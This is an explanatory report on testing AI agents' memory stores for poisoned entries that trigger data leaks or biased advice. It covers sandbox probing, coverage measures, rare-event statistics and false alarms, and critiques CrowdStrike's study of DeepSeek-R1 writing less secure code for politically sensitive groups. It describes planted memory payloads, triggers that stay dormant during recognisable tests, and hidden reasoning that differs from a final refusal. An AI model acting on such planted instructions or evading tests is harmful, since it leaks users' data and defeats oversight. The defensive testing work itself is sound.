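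Some payloads depend on several entries, and for these *MemPoison* also removes pairs. Its interaction measure is the sum of the two separate influences minus the influence of removing both:

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

According to *MemPoison*, removing single entries is not enough in these cases, but the formula suggests this is true only when the entries are redundant. Let *d* be 1 if a removal stops the harmful response and 0 if it doesn't. When the payload needs both entries, removing either one stops the response, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and single removals find the payload. When two entries each carry the whole payload, removing only one changes nothing, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and a tester who removes one entry at a time would miss both.

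Such copies occurred in *MemoryDojo*, where agents sometimes wrote the attacker's text, or a record of having followed it, back into memory during later tasks. In 13–32% of the tasks where the software retrieved a simple payload, it returned both the original and a later copy, depending on the memory system. The range was 20–53% for refined payloads. A tester can guard against this by removing groups of similar entries, or by comparing the agent with the same agent without any memories.

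The tester still has to interpret the comparison. Any difference between a chip's output and the golden design's is an error, but an agent's output can change for legitimate reasons. For example, removing a note that the user is vegetarian should change the agent's dinner suggestions. Two runs of the same copy may also differ in wording. Tool calls are easier to judge than replies, because there are few innocent explanations if the agent stops emailing a stranger when the tester removes one entry.

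## How would a rare-trigger screen of an agent's memory work?

No published study appears to have applied rare-net testing to an agent's memory. The two fields have met on the chip side, where Hasan and colleagues had a language model write test programs for processors. But researchers have already built most of the parts that a memory screen would need. Together they suggest the following procedure, which nobody has yet tried as a whole:

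1. Copy the agent and its memory store into a sandbox, an isolated environment with dummy tools that only appear to work.
2. Collect topics from a fixed list, the user's past sessions and the stored entries.
3. Write probe sessions on single topics and pairs of topics, using invented personal data.
4. Run every probe in a new session, and log which entries reach the model and which tools it calls.
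5. Run the same probes without the store and compare the results.
6. If a suspicious difference appears, remove parts of the store to find the entry responsible.

### The sandbox copy

The copy should match the original in everything that affects retrieval or the model's behaviour, including the model version, the system prompt, the memory software and the order of the entries. Entry order made a large difference in the experiments of Piet and colleagues.

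A probe can also alter the store, because the agent may write new memories during the session. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes ten trials, each with a probe session, a harmless session and a second probe. The experiment partly tested whether the agent's actions in the first probe affected the planted instruction. A screen can avoid this problem by restoring the original store before each probe.

Dummy tools accept a request, report success and record what the agent tried to do. To test an email assistant, the tester would need dummy email tools and an invented inbox. Similar sandboxes already exist for other parts of an agent. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) tests a commercial one, SandyClaw, which runs an agent's skills and records the model's actions, network requests and file changes.

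Chip testers have learned that a test must not be recognisable. According to Voyiatzis and colleagues, a Trojan can stay dormant when it detects the signals that designers add for testing, and malware authors have long used the same method to evade analysis software. A planted memory entry could in principle also stay dormant during a recognisable test, so the invented names, dates and addresses should look ordinary.

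### Topics and probe sessions

A fixed list covers the subjects an attacker is most likely to want, such as tax and health. Past sessions add the subjects this user raises, in the user's own words and languages. The stored entries matter most for finding a planted instruction, because the instruction usually has to name its trigger.

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, developed a way to write tests from stored text. It is for systems that answer questions by searching documents cut into chunks. The method runs a set of questions, lists the chunks the system has never retrieved, and has a language model write new questions aimed at each one. It repeats this until it reaches a target or runs out of budget.

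The method also helps order the tests. On a collection of hospital records, choosing the question that would retrieve the most new chunks reached half of the attainable coverage in 248 questions, compared with 530 in random order. MERO ranks its vectors in a similar way.

But in the hospital collection of 2,160 chunks, 1,709 generated questions retrieved only 25.4% of the chunks, or about 549. The system returned three chunks per question, so most of its more than 5,000 results were repeats. The records all came from patients with one of four abdominal conditions, so a question written for one patient's chunk may often have retrieved another patient's.

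A screen might do better on a personal memory store, because such a store is probably more varied and the agents in Piet and colleagues' experiments retrieved eight or ten pieces at a time. If no probe retrieves a certain entry, the tester can put that entry directly into the model's context along with a request on its topic. This shows whether the model would act on the entry, but not whether the user could ever cause the software to retrieve it.

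With 20 topics, the tester writes 20 single-topic probes and 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 two-topic probes. The pairs test for payloads that need both topics, but they also repeat each topic 19 more times, each time with a different second topic. This is similar to how MERO activates each rare net repeatedly. Adding every group of three would require another 1,140 probes.

Each probe should contain a normal task, such as checking a tax calculation, and some distinctive invented details, such as an exact income. If those details later appear in an outgoing message, the tester knows which session they came from. The scanner in *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) uses this idea to test agent tools. It plants marker data in files and inputs, then checks whether the data reaches text that the model can see. A finding is evidence only for the scenario that the scanner ran. One message may not be enough for some payloads.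 *Hidden in Memory* used conversations of three to six turns to test for changes in what the assistant says.

A search for exact details can miss a leak if the agent rephrases them. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in an attack that makes agents include forbidden customer or patient identifiers in reports. The attack success rate was 19% when measured by matching words, but 88% when a language model judged the meaning. A tester would therefore want both checks.

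### What the log has to show

A log of tool calls may not show which memory entries reached the model. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies what such a log reveals about attacks in which a planted memory makes an agent send information to an outside address.

Some agents read their memory with a tool, and the log records each read. If the attacker's address is available only through that tool, the agent has to read its memory before it can send anything there. Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks. In other agents, the surrounding software picks the memory entries and adds them to the model's input without a tool call. In one comparison with GPT-4.1, the log contained a read of the payload in all 80 successful attacks on agents with the memory tool. It contained no such read in the 141 successful attacks on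 the other agents, because they had no way to read the payload with a tool.

In the four memory designs that Piet and colleagues tested, the memory software supplies the entries, so a tester would need that software to keep its own log. Leong points out that common monitoring standards already define a separate type of record for retrieval, so this requires no new technology.

The log also has to record which entries the agent retrieved. In another experiment, Leong put the malicious rule in the conversation but not in the memory store, and ran 108 sessions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent looked up a stored value in 15 of them. In ten of those sessions it retrieved only unrelated facts, in four it retrieved nothing, and in one it retrieved a fact it had just saved itself. A log that recorded only that a lookup happened would not distinguish these three outcomes.

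An earlier version of Leong's study recommended a detector for this pattern, a memory read followed by an email, as a first filter before checking the recipient. Leong has withdrawn that advice because harmless sessions often follow the same pattern, such as when an agent looks up a deadline in its memory and then emails the team.

The withdrawal is based on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The detector raised a false alarm in 24.7% of sessions when reading memory was optional and in 57.6% when the instructions required it. If one session in a hundred were an attack, only about one alert in 26 would be real, even at the lower rate.

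Checking the recipient did not prevent false alarms. Leong ran further sessions in which the user had a good reason to email a client, supplier or auditor. A check for outside addresses flagged all 129 of these emails, since they all went to outside addresses. Requiring both an outside address and an earlier memory read still flagged 58 of them, or 45%.

A sandbox screen should produce fewer such false alarms because the tester chooses the task for each session, which someone monitoring a user's real sessions can't do. If the task is only to explain a tax form, the agent has no reason to email anyone. If it sends an email anyway, the tester can repeat the session without the memory store and see whether the email disappears.

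### Two measures of coverage

The log gives the tester a first measure of how thorough the screen was:

retrieval coverage = entries retrieved at least N times / all entries

With N = 1, this is Kim and colleagues' chunk coverage. A higher N, as in MERO, allows for the chance that the model ignores an entry the first time. If the software searches by embedding, the tester can calculate the coverage of a set of opening messages without running the model.

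Suppose a store holds 400 entries and the software retrieves ten per message. If each probe is a single message, the 20 single-topic probes can retrieve at most 200 different entries, half of the store. All 210 probes together make 2,100 retrievals, an average of about five per entry. In practice, some entries will come up dozens of times and others never, so the tester would have to write more probes for the missed entries.

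Retrieval coverage isn't a useful measure for an explicit list, because every entry reaches the model in every session. Even in a searchable store, coverage can be high while payloads stay dormant. Leong tested this by planting examples of past tasks that favoured copying in an outside address, each written to match one of six kinds of work. The software delivered the planted example to GPT-4.1 in every trial, usually as the first result, but the attack's success rate varied widely.

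| Task | Successful attacks out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Meeting follow-up | 60 |
| Incident report | 58 |
| Budget or expenses | 18 |
| Work for a client | 3 |
| Project status | 2 |
| Compliance report | 0 |

The attack's success also depended on the wording of the example. For budget tasks, the attack succeeded in 14 of 30 trials when the example presented the outside address as established practice, and in 4 of 30 when it cited a mandatory audit rule. A probe can therefore retrieve the right entry and still fail because it gives the agent the wrong task.

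The second measure addresses this by testing the whole path from topic to action. The tester plants harmless payloads on purpose, each with a topic trigger and an effect that is easy to see, such as a call to a dummy tool. The measure is the share that the probes activate:

activation coverage = test payloads activated / test payloads planted

This corresponds to sampling Trojans to estimate a test set's coverage. Voyiatzis and colleagues made 112 variants of one Trojan, changing either the input bits it monitored or the pattern that triggered it. Software testers use the same principle in mutation testing, where they insert faults into a program and count how many their tests catch.

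Someone who hasn't seen the probe list should choose the trigger topics for the test payloads. Otherwise the payloads will leave out the same topics as the probes. Suppose that 60 of 100 test payloads have topics on the probe list and 40 do not, and that the probes activate 51 of the first group and 6 of the second. The overall coverage is 57%, but the separate rates of 85% and 15% would show that the probes work well on the topics they name and poorly elsewhere.

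Each test payload needs its own copy of the store, so that the payloads don't displace or influence each other. Running all 210 probes on 100 copies would take 21,000 sessions. The tester can avoid most of these by first calculating which probes would retrieve each payload and then running only those. If about five probes retrieve each payload, as the average suggests, running each of them once would take 500 sessions.

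A model may follow a harmless instruction more readily than a harmful one, in which case activation coverage would be too high. Some test payloads may also never act, even when the tester raises their exact topic. Chip testers can prove that a trigger is impossible before they discard it, but agent testers cannot, so discarding every payload that never acts would make the screen look better than it is.

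### Finding the responsible entry

Running the 210 probes with and without the store takes 420 sessions, or 1,260 if the tester runs each one three times. Repeated runs with the same store show how much the agent's behaviour varies by chance. A chip maker can use one set of test vectors on every chip of the same design, but every user has a different store. The tester can therefore reuse only the probes from the fixed list, and has to write those based on past sessions and stored entries for each user.

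Suppose a probe about tax leads to an email to an unknown address, and the email disappears without the store. To find the cause, the tester keeps half of the entries and repeats the probe. If the agent sends the email again, the responsible entry is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other. Repeating this shrinks the group of suspects:

400 → 200 → 100 → 50 → 25 → 13 → 7 → 4 → 2 → 1

Nine halvings are enough to find the right entry among 400, whereas removing one entry at a time could take up to 400 tests. If the tester can see from the log that only ten entries reached the model in that session, at most four halvings are needed. For this shorter search, the tester should delete entries from the text that the model receives, because deleting them from the store would let the software retrieve others in their place.

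Ahad and colleagues tested the closest published method. After a harmful result, it removes one entry at a time, starting with the most frequently retrieved, and runs the agents several times after each removal. It identifies the cause as the first entry whose removal stops the harm in most runs. The method found the planted entry in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarm in 14 harmless ones. In the three failures, a model kept including patient identifiers after the planted entry was gone, because other clinical text in the store had the same effect. Halving would have the same problem.

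*MemAudit*, by Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), also replays a harmful event with individual memories removed, as part of scoring their influence. Both methods begin after someone has noticed the harm. A dormant payload has not yet caused any, so the probes have to produce the first harmful event.

Halving works only if the effect repeats reliably. Suppose a payload fires in 80% of matching sessions and the tester runs one session per step. The payload is in the tested half about half of the time, and the test then has a 20% chance of missing it, so about one step in ten gives the wrong result. The chance of getting all nine steps right is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Running three sessions per step and counting any firing as a positive raises that chance to about 96%. A majority vote would work poorly here because it would usually miss a payload that fires in 40% of sessions.

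Some payloads need two entries at once. If the first split separates them, neither half produces the effect. The tester can then keep one half complete while repeatedly halving the other, which finds the first entry in eight steps, then switch halves to find the second. Copies of a payload are simpler because the tester can remove the first one found and start again. Ahad and colleagues warn that when an attack is spread over many entries, the number of combinations to test can double with each entry in the store.

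Finding the entry doesn't show whether it is malicious. A user may have asked the assistant to send every tax summary to an accountant. The assistant would also send an email with that note in memory and stop when the tester removed the note, and the user may be the only person who can say whether the accountant is real.

### Payloads without a clear output

The procedure works best when the payload makes the agent call a tool. It works less well when the payload only biases the agent's advice, as a false brand preference does. Payloads that bias advice are already in use outside the laboratory. Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft report from February 2026 that identified 31 companies in 14 industries planting entries in the memory of AI assistants.

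A single reply can't reveal a slight bias. Suppose an assistant recommends a brand in 30% of shopping sessions without a particular memory entry and in 40% with it. To detect the difference, the tester would have to run the same request many times with and without the entry and compare how often the brand is recommended. Even a clear difference might reflect what the user really likes.

Omissions are also easy to miss. An entry might lead the agent to leave out a cheaper alternative or a warning about a medicine, and the reply would still look complete. The tester would need to know what a good answer contains, or compare the reply closely with answers from the copy of the agent without the memory store.

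The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals an entry's effect. In experiments by Ahad and colleagues, one model's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority in 59 of 65 cases before the model included the forbidden identifiers, although the finished reports contained no such explanation. In the other six cases, the model included the identifiers without mentioning the document. Testers should therefore log the reasoning when they can, but an entry may have had an effect even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

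## How much does a run of clean tests prove?

If a screen finds nothing, the memory store may be clean, or the screen may have missed a payload. The screen can miss a payload because it stayed inactive even when a session raised the relevant topic, or because no session raised that topic. Repeating the probes helps only in the first case.

### Probes on the right topic

Suppose a payload has firing rate *p* on its topic. One probe misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the probes are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it fire at least once is

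P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At *p* = 0.85, one probe has a 15% chance of missing the payload, and two have a chance of 0.15² = 2.25%. To be 95% sure of catching it, the tester needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Firing rate | Chance of catching it in 3 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 99.7% | 2 |
| 0.15 | 39% | 19 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 59 |
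| 0.01 | 3% | 299 |

The rates 0.85 and 0.15 are the highest and lowest that Piet and colleagues measured for GPT-5-mini with a working memory. These are attack success rates, so the firing rates of stored payloads may be higher. In the screen with 210 probes, each of the 20 topics comes up 20 times, which is just enough for a firing rate of 0.15 if the second topic in a probe doesn't interfere.

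The same formula shows which firing rates are still plausible after *n* clean probes. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact upper limit with 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is close to −3. After 20 clean probes the exact limit is 13.9% and the rule gives 15%. After 300 clean probes both give about 1%.

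Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader of such a trial should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to agent tests, because if the log covers only emails, a payload that leaks data through a web request will produce a clean result every time it fires.

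A limit of 1% may still be too high. If a user has five sessions about tax in a year, a payload with a 1% firing rate has a 4.9% chance of acting at least once. If 100,000 such users have the same planted entry, it will leak data from about 4,900 of them.

### Repeats in an unchanged context

The formula assumes that every probe is a new draw with the same chance *p*. If the tester restores the same copy of the store each time, only the model's random choices vary between runs. The contents and order of the memories stay fixed, and they can affect the result more than those random choices do. When Piet and colleagues shuffled the harmless sessions, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points with searchable chunks and 33 with full history.

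The standard deviation of a rate between 0 and 100% can't be much above 50 points, so a value of 43 means the results for each order were close to all or nothing. A payload that always fired in three-quarters of the orders and never in the others would produce it. With full history, the payload fired every time in 14 of the 20 random orders. If it fired 30% of the time in the other six, the standard deviation would be 32 points, close to the measured value.

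The table uses these two invented payloads to show how often five probes would miss.

| Payload | Five probes in one random order | Five probes in five random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Fires always in 75% of orders, never in 25% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Fires always in 70% of orders, 30% of the time in the rest | 5% | 0.04% |

The formula for independent probes gives the figures in the last column. A tester who uses only one order could be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. A thousand more probes in a bad order would not help with the all-or-nothing payload.

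Software testers have a similar problem with "flaky" tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same program. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, distinguishes tests that vary by chance from tests that vary because hidden state has changed. Ordinary statistics works for chance variation. For hidden state, he recommends restoring the whole system to exactly the same state before each test. This makes the repeats independent, but they then measure the firing rate only in that state.

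Repeats therefore have to vary the context as well as the random seed. The tester can run some probes on the store as it is, since the user's next session will start from there. Other probes can use a shuffled store, or one with extra harmless sessions, because the user's store will keep changing. If a planted entry sends data away only after shuffling, that still counts as a detection.

The wording of the probe should vary too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times while keeping the meaning roughly the same. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. These were direct requests, not planted memories, but twenty copies of one tax question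 could be just as unrepresentative.

### Topics that nobody tested

Let *c* be the probability that the payload's topic is on the tester's list. If a payload never fires on other topics, the overall chance of catching it is

P(caught) = c × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

This can't exceed *c*, however large *n* becomes. A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more topics and more repeats. Suppose the budget is 200 sessions, the ten most likely topics include the trigger half the time, and the hundred most likely include it 90% of the time.

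| Firing rate | 10 topics, 20 probes each | 100 topics, 2 probes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.15 | 48% | 25% |

The longer list of topics is much better if payloads fire reliably, but if they don't, it is better to test fewer topics and repeat each test more often. *Hidden in Memory* reports rates of 56% or more for related requests, which favours the longer list.

Measuring *c* is much harder than measuring *p*. Repeated probes provide evidence about *p*, but a clean screen provides no evidence about topics it left out.

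### What Good–Turing estimation can say

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, it uses the number of categories that appear exactly once, *f*₁, in a sample of *n* observations:

probability that the next observation is in an unseen category ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one observation at random. Its category will be missing from the remaining observations only if it had appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such an observation is *f*₁/*n*. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 of a user's past sessions by topic and finds 40 topics that occur once. About 4% of the user's future sessions should then be on topics that aren't in the sample.

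The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of error that holds for any set of categories, whatever their frequencies. At 95% confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points either way with 1,000 observations, which is too wide to be useful for an estimate of 4%. With 100,000 observations, it is 1.6 points. Typical errors are smaller than these worst-case margins.

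In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the method to software releases, treating each report from a test user as an observation and each distinct defect as a category. The estimate *f*₁/*n*, which they describe as a cautious upper bound, is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of runs.

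The answer also depends on how finely the tester divides the categories. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) grouped 275 hospital admissions by the first four characters of the diagnosis code. They estimated that about 95% of admissions belonged to groups with fewer than five examples. The same records would look much better covered with broader groups. A tester who counts "health" as one topic will soon have seen it many times, even if the one drug that triggers a payload has never come up in a session.

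An attacker causes a more serious problem, because Good–Turing assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the sample. That is reasonable for a user's next session, unless the user's life has changed, but an attacker doesn't pick triggers by drawing from the user's sessions at random. An attacker who expects testers to try tax and health can put every trigger among the topics that the sample missed. The estimate would still be 4%, even though every trigger would be untested.

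The 4% does limit how often such a payload can act. If its trigger lies entirely within the unseen topics, at most about 40 of the next 1,000 sessions, on average, could set it off, though one may be enough to leak a diagnosis.

A tester could also apply Good–Turing to the probes themselves. Böhme proposes this for fuzzing, in which a program automatically generates many test inputs. Each kind of behaviour counts as a category. If no input has exposed an error, *f*₁/*n* estimates an upper bound on the probability that the next input will expose one. For an agent, each combination of retrieved entries and tool calls could be a category.

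But that number would describe the tester's probe generator, not the user. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same distinction between a fuzzer, which generates inputs in its own random way, and a population of people. The estimate also becomes less trustworthy if the tester keeps writing new probes for entries that earlier ones failed to retrieve, because this changes the source of the sample. Böhme's earlier *STADS* (2018) studied this bias in fuzzers that adjust their inputs based on what they have already found.

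### Estimating very rare outputs

Even on a tested topic, a payload may fire too rarely for ordinary repetition to catch it reliably. If it fires once in 10,000 probes on average, a tester needs about 30,000 probes for a 95% chance of seeing it. Researchers have developed more efficient ways to estimate how often a language model produces a rare output, but their experiments didn't involve agent memories, and each method needs certain inputs.

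**Extrapolation inside small models.** An early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tested estimation methods on models with one, two or four layers, tiny even then. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs, too few to see most of these events even once.

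Their main extrapolation method records the model's internal activations, the numbers from which it calculates its output. The method splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs the first part from each run with the second part from every run. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token.

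The extrapolation method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token and then corrects for the bias this introduces. That correction requires knowing how likely each input is, whereas extrapolation needs only random samples of inputs. Wu and Hilton drew every token in their test inputs independently, so the inputs were unlike real conversations.

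**Extreme-value forecasting.** In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of requests to predict the worst result in a large one. They measure the probability that the model responds to each request with the unwanted behaviour, then look only at the highest probabilities. *Q*(*n*) is the probability that one request in *n* exceeds. In their data, −log *Q*(*n*) roughly follows a power law, so it shrinks by a constant factor whenever *n* grows tenfold.

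For example, suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its value. If it shrinks by the same factor each time requests become ten times rarer, it will be 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. Those exponents correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The tester would have predicted a noticeable risk without seeing any request that risky.

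Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

The method assumes the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. The method also needs measurable probabilities to extrapolate from, which a tester who has seen only clean sessions doesn't have. A payload with a narrow trigger could break the pattern it extrapolates, because the payload's firing rate may jump from almost zero to 80% when the right subject comes up.

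**Importance sampling with a steered model.** Angell and colleagues keep the request fixed and make the model more likely to misbehave. They collect examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, calculate the average difference between the model's activations in the two groups, and add a multiple of that difference while the model is writing. They sample answers from this steered model and weight each one:

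weight = probability under the original model / probability under the steered model

Suppose 100 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model than under the steered one. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Plain sampling would produce about one harmful answer per 10,000 on average.

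The estimates largely agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples per request across 313 harmful requests and five open models, and they took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The plain samples also show that a single clean answer can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

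The method requires access to the model's weights, examples of the bad behaviour, and a reliable judge of the answers. Two newer methods relax some of these requirements:

- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a modified copy of the model without any examples of the rare event. On a small model, this was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. They warn that the samples can't certify that the copy covers every way in which the event could happen.
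- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, need no second model. They pause the original model partway through its answers and spend more of the remaining samples on the unusual beginnings that look likelier to lead to the event.

Both methods still estimate the risk for a fixed input. They could help a developer find a payload that rarely fires on a tax question, but only if someone thinks to ask about tax. The developer may not need an exact probability to find the payload. If a steered copy of the agent emails the user's income to a stranger, and stops when the developer removes one memory entry, that entry is worth inspecting.

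### False alarms

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that estimates that are too low hide real failures, while those that are too high cause false alarms. In a memory screen, false alarms can outnumber real detections because most stores are probably clean.

Suppose one store in 10,000 contains a payload. The screen catches 95% of payloads and wrongly flags 1% of clean stores. In a million stores, the results would be:

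| | With a payload | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| All stores | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged stores contain a payload. Someone who investigates the alerts will therefore find about 105 harmless stores for every real case, even though the screen's error rates make it look accurate.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many stores contain payloads, which is unknown. If one store in 100 did, about half of the flags would be correct. Such a screen is therefore much more useful to a company that already has evidence of an attack on its users than to one that checks everybody routinely.

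A second test of the flagged stores helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 90 real cases and 100 false alarms. But many false alarms would probably recur. For example, a note asking the assistant to send tax summaries to the user's accountant will cause an outgoing email in every test. If half of the false alarms had such a cause, about 5,000 would remain after the second test, and fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct. The follow-up has to use different evidence, such as who the recipient is or whether the user remembers making the request.

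Adding probes also makes false alarms more likely. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% per store over 210 independent probes requires a rate of at most about one in 21,000 per probe. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low takes about 63,000 probes of clean stores without a single false alarm.

Five of the 989,906 stores that the screen doesn't flag contain a payload, so a clean result lowers the probability of a payload from one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000. This assumes that the screen catches 95% of all payloads. If it catches 95% of only those with a listed topic, and the list includes 60% of triggers, it catches 57% of payloads overall. A clean result then lowers the probability only to about one in 23,000.

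## What has testing model responses topic by topic found?

One way to look for a topic trigger is to keep the task the same and change only the topic, which shouldn't affect the result if it is unrelated to the task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the largest published experiment of this kind, tests whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when the prompt mentions a subject politically sensitive in China. The experiment tested the model's weights, not an agent's memory.

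### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike, a US security company, prepared 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as web development and cryptography. Every prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Most prompts also named a kind of customer ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Tibet", "run by the Falun Gong"), or both. This gave 121 configurations, and each task ran five times in each of them:

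50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 responses per model

A second language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 of the responses for comparison, and the judge model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike ran the open-weight model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

Without any added phrase, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike summarises its findings as an increase of "up to 50%", which is a relative figure:

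27.2 / 19 = 1.43

The increase is therefore 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. A 50% increase would require a rate of 28.5%, which CrowdStrike does not report for any configuration.

Some of the increase may come from the industrial control system rather than Tibet. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports earlier CrowdStrike figures from the Washington Post, apparently from the same experiment. They include a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems when no place or group was named.

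| System described in the prompt | Vulnerable code | Increase over 19% | Increase over 22.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | – | – |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | 20% | – |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | 43% | 19% |
| Project for the Islamic State | 42.1% | 122% | 85% |

With the matched baseline in the last column, Tibet adds 4.4 points, about half of the original difference.

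Refusals complicate the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and 61% of those for the Islamic State. CrowdStrike probably left refusals out when calculating the 42.1%, since no whole number of responses out of 250 gives that percentage. The remaining requests may not be typical of the full set.

In some Falun Gong cases, the model noted in its written reasoning that the group was sensitive and planned the code in detail anyway, but then replied with only a one-sentence refusal. A tester who saw only the final reply would not know that the model had planned the code.

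CrowdStrike also describes a larger task, building a web app for a Uyghur community. The model built working sign-up and administration pages but no login check, so anyone could open them. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% of the apps stored passwords insecurely. The same request for a football fan club produced milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many times it ran either version.

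### Was the Tibet result selected?

Uren (2025) suspects CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results" in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, an article in a security newsletter carried by Lawfare. CrowdStrike's report gives a rate for one very specific scenario, but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other settings. Uren assumes those rates were lower.

Each configuration has 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 responses, about 48 of those were vulnerable. A difference this large would arise by chance roughly 3% of the time if all the responses were independent. That would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if CrowdStrike had tested only this configuration.

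With 121 configurations, about six would pass the 5% limit even if no phrase had any effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of comparisons:

0.05 / 121 ≈ 0.0004

The Tibet result falls well short of this limit, which would require a rate of about 33%. Even if the true rate were 19% everywhere, the highest of 120 measured rates would typically be 25% or 26%, not far below the rate CrowdStrike reports. Against the matched baseline of 22.8%, the Tibet difference isn't significant even without a correction, since chance would produce one that large about a quarter of the time. With that baseline, the Islamic State result comes close to the corrected limit if CrowdStrike did leave out the refusals.

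This check may be too harsh on CrowdStrike, because the 250 responses are five answers to each of 50 tasks. Some tasks probably produce vulnerable code almost every time and others almost never, so chance would affect the totals less. Comparing the two configurations task by task could give much stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike hasn't published the results for each task.

A better test would combine all the configurations that mention Tibet. The list of phrases suggests how CrowdStrike arrived at 121. It has 12 general settings and 9 places or groups, counting "none" in each, and 13 named organisations. If CrowdStrike combined every general setting with every place or group and used the named organisations alone, the total is

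12 × 9 + 13 = 121

Tibet would then appear in 12 configurations with 3,000 responses. With only eight places or groups to compare against "none", an increase of about three percentage points would be significant after correction. CrowdStrike states that mentions of Tibet, the Falun Gong and Uyghurs led to significantly less secure code, and it may have used a test like this. But it gives neither the combined rates nor the p-values, so Uren's objection still applies to the only figure that readers can check.

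### Attempts to repeat the result

*gersonkroiz's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a failed attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's findings. The attempt compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and found no noticeable difference. Using a simpler judge that looked for specific flaws didn't help. gersonkroiz cautions that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replicators had no background in security.

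The replication also used only 100 responses per condition, which gave it about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%. Its failure to detect one is therefore weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result.

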